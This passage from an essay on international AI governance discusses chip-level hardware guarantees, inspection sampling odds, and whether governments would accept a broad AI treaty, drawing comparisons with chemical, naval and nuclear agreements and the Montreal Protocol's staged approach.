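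Governments would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware guarantees, suggest that rival blocs could each build a security processor and that the AI chip would work only if both processors gave the same answer. An international body would supervise production and keep a register of factories, chips and data centers. Inspectors might take apart one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

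1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

That may deter a large fraud but not a small one. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one device. Two security processors would also cost more than one, though Aarne and Petrie expect the cost to stay small compared with that of the AI chip.

### Would governments sign a broad agreement?

Each provision that closes a gap in an agreement also gives someone another reason to refuse it, so a broad agreement may fail completely, as the full nuclear test ban did before 1963. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for their AI treaty. They also concede that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information.

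The two chemical treaties had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. By the time governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, most of them no longer wanted chemical weapons, and negotiators had worked on the text for more than a decade. Large chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products they sold. An AI company has no comparable substitute for a more capable model, and its government may want the model for military use. In this respect, an AI agreement would be more like the naval and nuclear ones, whose members insisted on keeping the ships and weapons they valued most.

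An AI agreement could start with limited restrictions, as the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol's first version covered only eight chemicals and did not fully ban any of them, but it had a voting procedure and regular scientific reviews. Scher and colleagues likewise describe a staged approach that begins with transparency and builds toward the full treaty. For example, members might register sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. But this would give a government planning to cheat more time to hide its smaller sites.

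A narrow first agreement on AI would be more useful if it required large chip clusters to be registered and gave evaluators access, even if it set few limits on training. Both measures would show where activity was moving, and they would require less of governments than a ban on research. They would not guarantee later limits, since any country that benefited from a gap could still vote against closing it, and under a unanimity rule that one vote would keep the gap open.
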